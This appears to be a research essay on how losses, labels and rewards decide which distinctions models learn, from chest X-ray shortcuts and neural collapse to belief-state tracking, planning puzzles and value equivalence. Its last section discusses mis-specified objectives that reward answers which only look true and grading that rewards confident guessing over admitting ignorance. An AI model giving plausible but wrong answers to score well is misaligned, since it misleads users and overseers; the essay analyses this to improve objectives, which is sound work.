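Radiologists' reports contain more detail than labels, but training on them does not remove the problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to match images with text. Five detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in patients who also had chest drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based score adjusted for how common the disease is. The sixth is a weak exception, because it did no better than chance at detecting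 pneumothorax in another collection of X-rays. Training on reports that mention both the collapsed lung and the drain rewards a model for representing both, but does not stop it from using one as a clue to the other.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap in one of these models, MedCLIP. A classifier fitted to the model's frozen features had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The researchers appear to have ranked patients with drains only against each other. A drain gives no clue within such a group, so the small gap does not rule out a shortcut. The drain labels were also unreliable, missing a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

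In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model trained on labels for 124 findings, including chest drains. The model detected an ordinary pneumothorax no worse in patients without a drain, with an AUC of 0.986 for them and 0.981 overall. The largest drop, to 0.968, was for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup in the study that the training labels did not record. Seah and colleagues take this as circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help.

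The explanation is uncertain, because labelling drains does not remove the reward for using them to predict pneumothorax. The extra labels may have helped the network learn better features of the lung, or the network may have had better data. The study did not compare the network with one trained without the extra labels. Pneumothoraces are also harder to see when a patient is lying down. Most of the researchers worked for the vendor, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

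### How training can erase differences within a class

In the two-label example, training does not reward the network for distinguishing A1 from A2, and continued training can also remove that distinction from the last layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers that already classified nearly all their training images correctly. Across seven data sets and three types of network, they observed a pattern they named neural collapse, in which the last-layer activity for the images of each class converged towards a single point, the class average.

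The class averages also spread as far apart as they can. With C equally common classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). With only the labels A and B, the two classes end up at opposite points, while A1 and A2 end up at the same point. After a complete collapse, no new last layer could tell A1 from A2 in the training images. If each of the four subtypes had its own label, they would sit at the corners of a tetrahedron.

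Papyan and colleagues found that robustness and accuracy on new images improved as the collapse progressed, but they measured the collapse on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not occur on test images, and describes several settings in which more collapse in training coincided with worse performance on test images or new tasks. New images of A1 and A2 may therefore still produce different activity.

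Label smoothing, a common technique for preventing overconfidence, encourages tight clusters more directly. It replaces the usual target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others with

new target = (1 − α) × old target + α / K

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. A photograph of a cat that looks slightly like a dog then has the same target for "dog" as for "truck".

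Label smoothing greatly reduces how much a network can lower its loss by refining small probabilities. With two classes and α = 0.1, the best report at posterior q is 0.9q + 0.05, so the posterior can still be recovered exactly from the report. But the curvature of the Bayes risk at a posterior of 1% falls from 101 to about 15. Separating two equal-sized groups with probabilities of 1% and 3% lowers the smoothed loss by only 0.0006, compared with 0.0027 under ordinary log loss.

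Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing pulled the training images of each class into tighter clusters and erased information about which other classes an image resembled. They tested the effect on distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout misclassified 0.67% of test images, and its student 0.74%. When label smoothing replaced dropout, the teacher's error fell to 0.59% but the student's rose to 0.91%.

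Later work disputes how general this is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) argues that the relations between classes survive smoothing and that similar classes become easier to tell apart. According to *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022), the result depends on the temperature, a setting that softens the teacher's probabilities before the student copies them. With a smoothed teacher, high temperatures push the student's representations of an image towards similar classes. Smoothing removes some detail, but losing it does not always harm the student.

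### Higher accuracy and less useful features

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine losses on ImageNet. They trained eight networks with each loss, froze them, and fitted linear classifiers to their last-layer features for eight other tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the losses and tasks. Class separation is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. It approaches 1 as the images of each class collapse to a single point.

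| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Bird species | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 77.0 | 0.35 | 55.4 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Log loss with a penalty on large outputs | 77.7 | 0.60 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax (log loss on angles) | 77.9 | 0.64 | 45.4 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 21.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

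Ordinary log loss gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the best features for most other tasks. Across the nine losses, class separation and average accuracy on the new tasks had a rank correlation of −0.93. The task of classifying pet breeds was an exception. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are ImageNet classes, so training on the ImageNet labels had already rewarded most of the distinctions the new task needed.

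Accuracy on the original labels can stay the same despite this change. In an experiment using only the cosine softmax loss, raising its temperature from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but accuracy on car models fell from 38.6% to 25.7%.

Most of the missing detail was easy to restore by fine-tuning the whole networks on the new tasks. When Kornblith and colleagues did this, average accuracy was 86.2% for networks first trained with log loss, 85.1% for cosine softmax and 85.6% for squared error. The loss had mainly affected how much detail reached the final features. The earlier layers were similar whichever loss was used, and clear differences appeared only in the last third of the layers.

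### Finer labels

If coarse labels don't train a network to make a distinction, finer labels should help. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) tested this with ImageNet21k, a large image collection whose labels form a hierarchy. Networks pretrained on the most specific labels did better on the standard ImageNet task than those pretrained on coarser ones.

The paper also proves a version of this result for simplified data. A network trained on coarse labels learns only the common or easy features well, while one trained on fine labels also learns rarer features, which help on difficult images where the common ones are weak or missing. The argument resembles gradient starvation. If the label is just "dog", a feature that all dogs share is enough to make the loss small, so the network has little left to gain from learning the features of particular breeds.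 When the labels name the breeds, the shared feature is no longer enough.

Adding more labels does not always help. In experiments on photographs of plants and animals, the benefit depended on whether the labels formed a meaningful hierarchy and how well the pretraining labels matched the final task. Dividing pneumothorax cases by the day of the week, for example, would add labels without training a network to detect more detail in the lungs.

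### Reconstruction without labels

Some training objectives use no labels. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a representation and then reconstructs the image from it. The loss is usually the squared error over all the pixels, so every visible detail affects the loss, but a detail that changes few pixels affects it only slightly. In a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray, a thin line 100 pixels long at the edge of a collapsed lung covers 0.2% of the image.

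A linear autoencoder with K dimensions keeps the K directions in which the images vary most. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested whether those directions are useful for recognition by training ordinary classifiers on filtered images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. Accuracy was 45% when the images kept only the highest-variance directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the lowest-variance directions, which account for 20%.

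Autoencoders also learned the low-variance directions last, and far more slowly. Reconstruction and recognition can still be compatible. When Balestriero and LeCun added a classification loss to an autoencoder, its reconstruction error stayed the same and its features became much better for recognition. At one level of reconstruction error, accuracy on ten ImageNet classes ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A representation with enough capacity can hold the details needed for both tasks, but the reconstruction error barely indicates whether it does.

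Changing the task can change which details are worth learning. Masked autoencoders have to fill in hidden patches of an image, and Balestriero and LeCun note that masking raised the autoencoders' accuracy on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. The best patch size varied between data sets, and on some simple images most kinds of masking made the features worse. They also proved that adding random Gaussian noise to the pixels makes no difference in the linear case.

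### Detail that survives without a label

Networks often keep distinctions that their labels do not record. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the last-layer features of the network trained on 20 groups. Bears made up a fifth of the large carnivores, but 36% of a cluster with many errors and 6% of a cluster with few. The features therefore held some information about which animals were bears, although all the large carnivores had the same label. On the bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the subsets.

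Sourget and colleagues could also predict patients' sex, age and, less reliably, race from the features of their six models. A linear classifier on MedCLIP's features had an AUC of only 0.59 for sex, but a small nonlinear network reached 0.94. Reports sometimes mention a patient's sex or age, so training on that text may have rewarded encoding some of this information.

These results are consistent with the two-label example, which shows only that the second bit does not lower the loss. A learner penalised for every bit it kept, as in rational inattention, would discard such a bit. Building a feature seems to be much harder for a network than keeping one, so a distinction can survive if it is already present in the input or in a pretrained network. It can also survive because the network needs it to work out the label. Bears and leopards look different, so a network may have to recognise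 each separately before it can put both in the same group.

Whether the detail reaches the last layer depends on the loss and on how long training continues. Earlier layers are more likely to contain it, as the fine-tuning results suggest. Like a feature that a shortcut makes redundant, a distinction is most likely to be missing if it is hard to compute.

This makes hidden subsets difficult to find automatically. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore many of the differences that define these subsets, yet researchers search for them by clustering the network's features. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that hospital records may not record the subgroups that methods such as group DRO rely on. If somebody already suspects that a distinction matters, such as whether a pneumothorax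 has been treated, it is more reliable to have experts label it in the test images and report the model's performance on each group.

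## What prediction and reward make a model learn about its world

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) throughout a large collection of text, using log loss. The text supplies its own labels, because the correct prediction is always the token that comes next. Most developers then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and is trained to maximize a reward based on the results.

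Both objectives reward a model's knowledge of the world only indirectly. Prediction rewards any knowledge that helps the model predict text, and reinforcement learning rewards any that leads to better actions. In simple settings, researchers can work out exactly which knowledge an objective rewards and then check whether models have it.

### Histories with different futures

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) discusses a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A reader who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three positions comes next, so the reader assigns each a probability of 1/3. After each new digit, the reader updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The current probabilities are the reader's belief state.

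After the digits 01, the coin flip must come next. After 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the pattern's 0 or its 1. Both histories therefore give even odds for the next digit, but they lead to different predictions for the digit after it. If the next digit is 0, for example, the one after it must be 0 if the history was 01 and 1 if it was 10. A predictor that treated the two histories as the same would predict the next digit equally well, but its loss on the following digit would be about 0.45 nats higher on average.

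A perfect predictor has to tell two histories apart exactly when they imply different probabilities for some later text. This applies strictly to a recurrent network, which must carry everything it needs forward in a memory of fixed size. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can look back at earlier tokens at every step, so it could ignore a distinction until it affects the next token. Shai and colleagues concede that the need to track these distinctions early is much less obvious for transformers, and they treated it as a hypothesis to test.

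Researchers trained small transformers on hidden Markov models, which are sources that move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression on the 64 numbers in the network's final layer recovered this fractal. However, in Mess3 the belief state and the next-token probabilities contain the same information, so this result doesn't show that the network represents more than those probabilities.

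Another source gave a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token. It generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if they differ. The distances between belief states in the network's activity closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers could recover the belief states only from all the layers together. The final layer no longer represented them well, which makes sense because it is used only to predict the next token.

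These sources had at most five hidden states, and the experiments did not test whether the networks used the belief states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) went further on both points in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, without training the models on any of them. Linear probes recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the model's belief state with an unrelated one made its predictions much worse, while comparable edits that kept the right belief state made them only slightly worse.

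The team chose sources that the models could predict well, so the results do not show how often models fail to track a source. The models' outputs also did not make full use of the information in their belief states. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a formula that uses only the last three to five tokens. For most combinations of model and source, a readout trained on the model's internal activity predicted better than the model's own output.

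### What a rare fact is worth

A perfect predictor would learn every distinction that affects any later token, but a real model has limited data and capacity. Since the training loss is an average over tokens, the value of a piece of knowledge is

value per token = how often it helps × nats saved each time

Suppose that learning an obscure town's name raises the probability a model gives the right word from 4% to 80%. This lowers the loss on that word by ln 20, or about 3 nats. If the fact comes up once in a million tokens, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.000003 nats per token. Learning a punctuation pattern that lowers the loss by only 0.01 nats, but on one token in a hundred, lowers the average by 0.0001 nats per token, about 33 times as much.

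Whether the model learns the fact depends on which resource is scarce. Three nats are about 4.3 bits, so in the description-length account of Marty and colleagues, a fact that takes 50 bits to describe saves more bits than that after 12 appearances, or about 12 million tokens of text. A training run on ten trillion tokens would include the fact ten million times. If data were the only limit, the model would learn this fact and many far rarer ones.

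A model's limited capacity affects which facts it learns. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could store about 72 million facts of 50 bits each if it stored nothing else. If the text contains more facts than that, the model does best to keep those that reduce its prediction loss most per bit of storage. It would therefore keep a common punctuation habit rather than the name of a rarely mentioned town if both took up the same space.

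The loss doesn't depend on what readers need. Mispredicting a digit in a drug dose adds as much to it as mispredicting an equally surprising adjective. Developers can increase how much learning a fact reduces the loss by repeating the documents that contain it. If the town's name appeared 33 times as often, learning it would reduce the loss as much as learning the habit. Knowledge with many uses has a similar advantage without repetition. Arithmetic helps predict invoices, recipes and football reports, and the reductions in loss add up.

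### Finding a path without planning it

Training can also fail to teach a model something that would be very valuable for it to know. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead outwards from a central point, and the model sees a shuffled list of all the links and the name of a goal at the end of one path. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because choosing the right path requires looking ahead to see where each one ends. It is simpler to trace the links back from the goal.

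Ordinary next-token training uses teacher forcing, which means the model sees the correct earlier tokens while it predicts each new one. Once the model sees the second point on the path, it can find the third by looking up the one link that leads outwards from the second. It can fit every later point the same way, without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's movements.

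Researchers trained several networks on 200,000 puzzles, including GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All of them fitted the training puzzles perfectly. On new puzzles with the same layout and d paths, they chose the right path about one time in d, as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, most of the networks followed the path it began to its end almost every time.

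Planning does lower the loss here. With five paths, a model that guesses the first step has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats per puzzle, and a model that plans has a loss of zero. But if the solution needs five operations in a row and the network has ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and getting four of the five operations right lowers the loss no more than getting none right. The network could have learned each operation separately from the later points on the path, but the cheat has already reduced the loss on those points to almost nothing. The networks then memorised the first step for every training puzzle, so planning could no longer lower their training loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that more data would not prevent the cheat itself, because it works on every puzzle.

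Even networks trained from scratch solved the puzzle when they had to write the path backwards from the goal. The links and the path were the same as before, but each step was now easy to learn. In another experiment, the networks had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone, without seeing the earlier answer tokens. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, where GPT-2 Large learned the points nearest the goal first. In most cases, though, the networks could not even fit the training data.

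*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) also reports that predicting several future tokens at once succeeds on these puzzles where next-token prediction fails. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cautions that better behaviour under this objective does not guarantee a consistent internal model, because shortcuts may remain.

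The failure matters less for a model that writes out its reasoning, because it can trace the path back from the goal before it answers. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which also studies hidden planning on such puzzles, avoids reinforcement learning for this reason. The puzzle is better evidence of what next-token training teaches a model to do within a single step than of what a model can do when it writes out its reasoning.

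### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model that predicts almost perfectly may still not learn the law that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits from ten million solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the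 same search applied to its answers found the correct law every time.

Part of the failure may come from the test. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, yet the simulated planets are so light that their mass barely affects their orbits. A model therefore has almost no way to work out the mass from the orbit. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits should reveal both masses, and the resulting formula was just as nonsensical.

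The objective did little to make the model learn about forces. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with gravity. Once a model can continue an ellipse accurately, learning the force law hardly improves its predictions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the data format was also to blame. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing in the format indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Log loss also depends only on the probability given to the correct token, so a close guess scores no better than a distant one. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the model's token representations with an R² of only about 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances reliably.

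Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and the log loss with squared error, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. Their transformers then learned to fit ellipses. When they also gave the model only the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. The force law was apparently the easier way to predict the next position when the model had no long stretch of orbit to fit a curve to. Fitting ellipses and computing forces both predict orbits, so the aim of accurate prediction alone does not determine which one a model learns.

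Vafa and colleagues found a related pattern in models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the right legal moves.

They also gave boards random labels of 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on 100 examples at a time, and measured how well the models' new answers separated different boards, with 1 being a perfect score. The transformer scored 0.62 with Othello training and 0.84 without it, and the other four designs also scored lower with it. The trained models were more likely to give two boards the same answer if the boards had the same legal moves. Models that did better on tests of this kind were also better at learning new tasks about the board.

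This seems to conflict with the theory of belief states. A perfect predictor should distinguish two boards with the same legal moves now, because they will usually allow different moves later. The models may represent the board, but not where fine-tuning can easily use it. Earlier studies had found the board in the internal activity of Othello models, and the network trained on random bits had lost its belief states by the final layer. Probing every layer of the same models before fine-tuning them would test this.

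### What reward makes worth modelling

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may plan with a model of its environment. It could learn that model by prediction, but many details of an environment don't affect how well the agent does. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) works out which details the model can safely leave out.

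A planner repeatedly updates its estimate v of how good each state is. For a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, the update is

new v(s) = E[reward + γ × v(next state)]

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models of the environment are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same updates for all of them. For planning with that set, replacing one model with the other makes no difference.

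Suppose an action leads to states A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the agent values them at 10, 10 and 0. The expected value is 8. A model with probabilities of 0.8, 0 and 0.2 also gives 8, so the agent has no reason to learn how A differs from B. If the agent also has a second goal, for which B is worth 10 and the other states are worth 0, the expected value for that goal is 5, but the false model gives 0. Only the true probabilities give the right expected value for both goals.

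Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and that a rich enough collection leaves only the true one. But the set may shrink slowly. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, 39,600 independent numbers describe the transitions. Under their bound, a model that is correct for every policy and ten value functions may still have as many as 36,000 degrees of freedom.

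This freedom is useful when a model's capacity is limited. In small test environments, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained on log loss to predict the next state. Planning worked better with the value-equivalent models, especially when the researchers restricted the models' capacity. A small predictive model uses some of its capacity on details that planning doesn't require. Grimm and colleagues also interpret MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games, as approximately applying value equivalence with many policies and value functions.

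Value equivalence depends on someone choosing the right policies and value functions in advance. In *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), the agent instead uses rate-distortion theory to choose its own learning target. The target may be an action that is slightly worse than the best one but takes much less information to identify. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) extends this method to whole environments. The agent aims to learn a simplified version of the environment whose errors in value stay within a limit. As the limit approaches zero, the simplified version becomes exactly value equivalent to the real environment.

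*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) uses three slot machines to show how a penalty on information affects which options an agent tries. The agent's best guesses of the machines' payoffs are −1, 0 and 1, but it is uncertain about all three. When the penalty is small, the agent tries all of the machines. As the penalty grows, it stops playing the machine it expects to be worst, and then the middle one.

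When the penalty for using information is very high, the algorithm plays all three machines equally often. This cannot be the best strategy, because always playing the most promising machine requires no more information and earns more. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities and runs for a fixed number of rounds. A high penalty makes the change in each round tiny, so training probably stopped long before the algorithm reached the best strategy, and unfinished training can look like a lack of incentive to learn.

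### What an agent must know to reach many goals

An agent that can succeed at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state.

The proof shows how to estimate how often an agent's actions have a given effect by watching which goals it chooses. Suppose a sticky door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot can either turn left and aim for the door to open at most k times in 100 pushes, or turn right and aim for it to open more than k times. A capable robot turns right when k is small and left when k is large, and it switches near k = 30. An observer who sees only these turns can estimate how often the door opens, and can do the same for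 every other action in the environment.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes its environment fully and that its choices are not random. The environment must have a finite number of states, offer at least two actions, keep the same probabilities over time and allow the agent to get from any state to any other. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every goal with up to n steps. If P is the true probability of a transition, an observer can then recover it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

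√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for the sticky door is at most about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 1%, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. The agent may therefore know almost nothing about rare events, much as a language model may not learn rare facts. Longer goals require more accurate knowledge, even from an agent that often fails. With n = 1,001 and δ = 0.5, the bound for the door falls to about 0.03.

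Richens and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The recovered world model still became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

The result does not hold for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even rough transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. An agent choosing between two actions needs to know which is better, but not by how much. A next-token predictor also looks only one step ahead, but the proof does not apply to it because it outputs probabilities, and log loss rewards it for getting them right. Zero-one loss would reward it only for picking the most likely token, which does not require accurate probabilities.

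*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything, provided δ is below one half. For agents whose choices are not random, a much smaller set of goals with only two alternatives each is enough.

These theorems concern what an observer can work out from an agent's behaviour. They do not show that the agent plans with a world model. They also assume an agent that already succeeds at many goals, so they do not show that training on many goals produces such an agent.

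### Does a broader objective lead to broader knowledge?

The world-model theorem and the work on value equivalence suggest that a model has to learn more about its world when its objective requires it to use that knowledge in more ways. With one value function, the agent could treat A and B as the same state, but a second goal required it to tell them apart. Next-token prediction on varied text is a very broad objective, which may be why ordinary language models can track the hidden states of sources they have never seen.

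The path puzzle is a counter-example, because the objective rewarded planning and the networks still did not learn to plan. Adding more goals of the same kind would not have helped. Writing the path backwards helped because it broke the task into steps that the networks could learn one at a time. A broad objective makes more knowledge useful, but the network must also be able to reach that knowledge through small improvements.

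The orbit model fits the rule better. It learned from an enormous amount of data, but only for one task, which an ellipse was enough to solve. Researchers could test the rule by training networks on orbits together with several other tasks that depend on mass and force, such as predicting collisions, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. If breadth matters, the networks should apply the same law of gravity to every sample once the tasks are varied enough. If they still use a different law for each task, the difficulty of finding a common one is probably the larger obstacle.

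Covering more can also make a model less accurate when its capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best predictive model of a given size can be wrong about the values an agent needs, even when another model of that size would get them exactly right. Adding goals to a small model's objective could therefore make it worse at the original ones, just as giving bone density more weight left fewer bits for heart size.

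Some knowledge about an environment is unnecessary no matter how many goals an agent has there. Richens and colleagues point out that if two properties always change together because one causes the other, an agent can reach every goal in that environment without knowing which is the cause. If somebody changed the environment, for example by controlling one of the properties directly, the agent would need to know. Training in varied environments can therefore teach a model things that varied goals in a single environment cannot.

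What an agent learns about its world also depends on how developers define success. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can achieve them all without knowing the world behind its observations. In the extreme case, every state looks the same to the agent, and it has nothing to learn. A reward based on human ratings comes close to such a goal when the raters see only the model's answer and cannot check whether it is true.

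## When a flawed objective leaves safety-relevant distinctions unlearned

An objective is mis-specified if it scores some outcomes differently from how its designers would, for example by rewarding answers that only look true. Such an objective can lead a model to give wrong answers even when it has the knowledge to give right ones. It can also reward that knowledge too little for the model to learn it, a problem that is harder to repair.

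### The value of a distinction

Suppose there are two kinds of case, which make up shares π and 1 − π of the training data. The model chooses a response a, and L₁(a) and L₂(a) are the expected losses of that response on the two kinds, given everything else the model already uses. A model that cannot tell the kinds apart has to respond to both in the same way. The value of the distinction is how much the expected loss falls when the model can choose a response for each:

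value = min [π L₁(a) + (1 − π) L₂(a)] − [π min L₁(a) + (1 − π) min L₂(a)]

where each minimum is over the possible responses.

Suppose a user tells a file-management assistant to delete a folder, and the assistant can either delete it or ask first. In this example, which uses invented figures, the folder holds the only copy of something important in 1% of requests. Deleting an only copy has a loss of 10, asking a needless question has a loss of 0.1, and everything else has no loss. The expected loss per request is 0.1 if the assistant always deletes and 0.099 if it always asks. If it can tell which folders hold an only copy, it can ask only about those and have no loss, so learning the distinction reduces the expected loss by 0.099 per request compared with always asking.

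If the objective checks only whether the folder is gone, deleting it is best in every case, so learning the distinction does not reduce the loss. The same is true whenever one response is best for both kinds of case, even if their losses differ. The medical labels that did not distinguish treated from untreated patients are an example.

A distinction is also worth little if one kind of case is rare or has a small weight. A model can always treat every case like the common kind, so the distinction is worth at most the share of rare cases times the extra loss on each. If deleting an only copy has a loss of 1 instead of 10, the distinction is worth 0.01. It is worth the same if the loss stays at 10 but only one request in a thousand involves an only copy.

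A model may also gain little from learning a distinction if another cue covers most of the cases in training. Suppose 95% of the only copies are in folders named "originals", and no other folder has that name. A model that asks about those folders and deletes the rest has an expected loss of 0.005, so learning what an only copy is can reduce its loss by at most that amount. As in other cases of the shortcut problem, the cue fails for users who name their folders differently, and for them the value of learning the distinction returns to 0.099.

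Finally, the distinction may be too hard to be worth learning. To recognise an only copy, the model might have to compare the contents of several drives. If learning to do this is worthwhile only when it reduces the loss by more than 0.02 per request, it is worthwhile under the original objective but not under any of the altered ones.

Raising the penalty for the worse error encourages a model to learn the distinction only up to a point. If deleting an only copy had a loss of 1,000, a model that could not recognise one would ask about every folder, and its expected loss would still be 0.099. Learning a distinction reduces loss substantially only if both ways of ignoring it lead to a high loss.

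Extra weight or extra examples can help a model learn a distinction when the relevant cases are rare. But if the objective scores both kinds of case the same, the designers have to change the scoring.

### Knowing and guessing

Suppose a language model's best answer has a 90% chance of being right on half of a test's questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that answers every question averages 0.6 points per question. A model that can tell its guesses from its knowledge also scores best by answering every question, so its average is the same.

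If each wrong answer loses a point, a model that answers everything averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A model that can identify which of its answers are guesses can skip those questions and average 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, so making the distinction now adds 0.2 points per question.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Best score without the distinction | Best score with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
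| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distinction is most valuable at a penalty of 1.5, where a model that hadn't learned it would score the same whether it answered everything or nothing. At a penalty of 9, the distinction is worthless again, because even the answers with a 90% chance of being right gain nothing on average.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that declining to answer is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever a model believes about the correct answer. They propose that each question should state a confidence target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper lists a penalty of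 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Their aim is to make grading fair and explicit, but varying the confidence target would also give models more reason to learn fine distinctions. A test with targets spread from 0 to 100% would reward those distinctions at every level of confidence, as a proper loss does.

Kalai and colleagues also looked at how ten popular benchmarks grade "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, could still score it below a fair answer that contained invented details. Benchmarks influence training even though they are not training objectives, because developers choose training methods that raise benchmark scores and often use the same kind of grading as the reward in reinforcement learning.

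Better grading later in training can lead a model to admit that it doesn't know something, but it can't remove the ignorance itself. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to predict text should have an error rate at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear just once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

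### Rewarding stated confidence

A reward can also score how confident the model says it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best report is q = p, and the expected reward is then p². In the example above, a model that recognises its guesses averages (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45, while a model that reports 60% for every answer averages 0.36. The distinction is worth 0.09.

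With the squared penalty, a model that reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of p², where p is the probability that its answer is right, so it still does best to give the answer most likely to be right. A log-loss penalty would not guarantee this. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average if the model honestly reported 50% confidence, but an answer that is certainly wrong would earn 0 if the model reported no confidence in it.

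Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have to guess. Their reward gave an accuracy of 62.1%, close to the 63.0% from training with a right-or-wrong reward.

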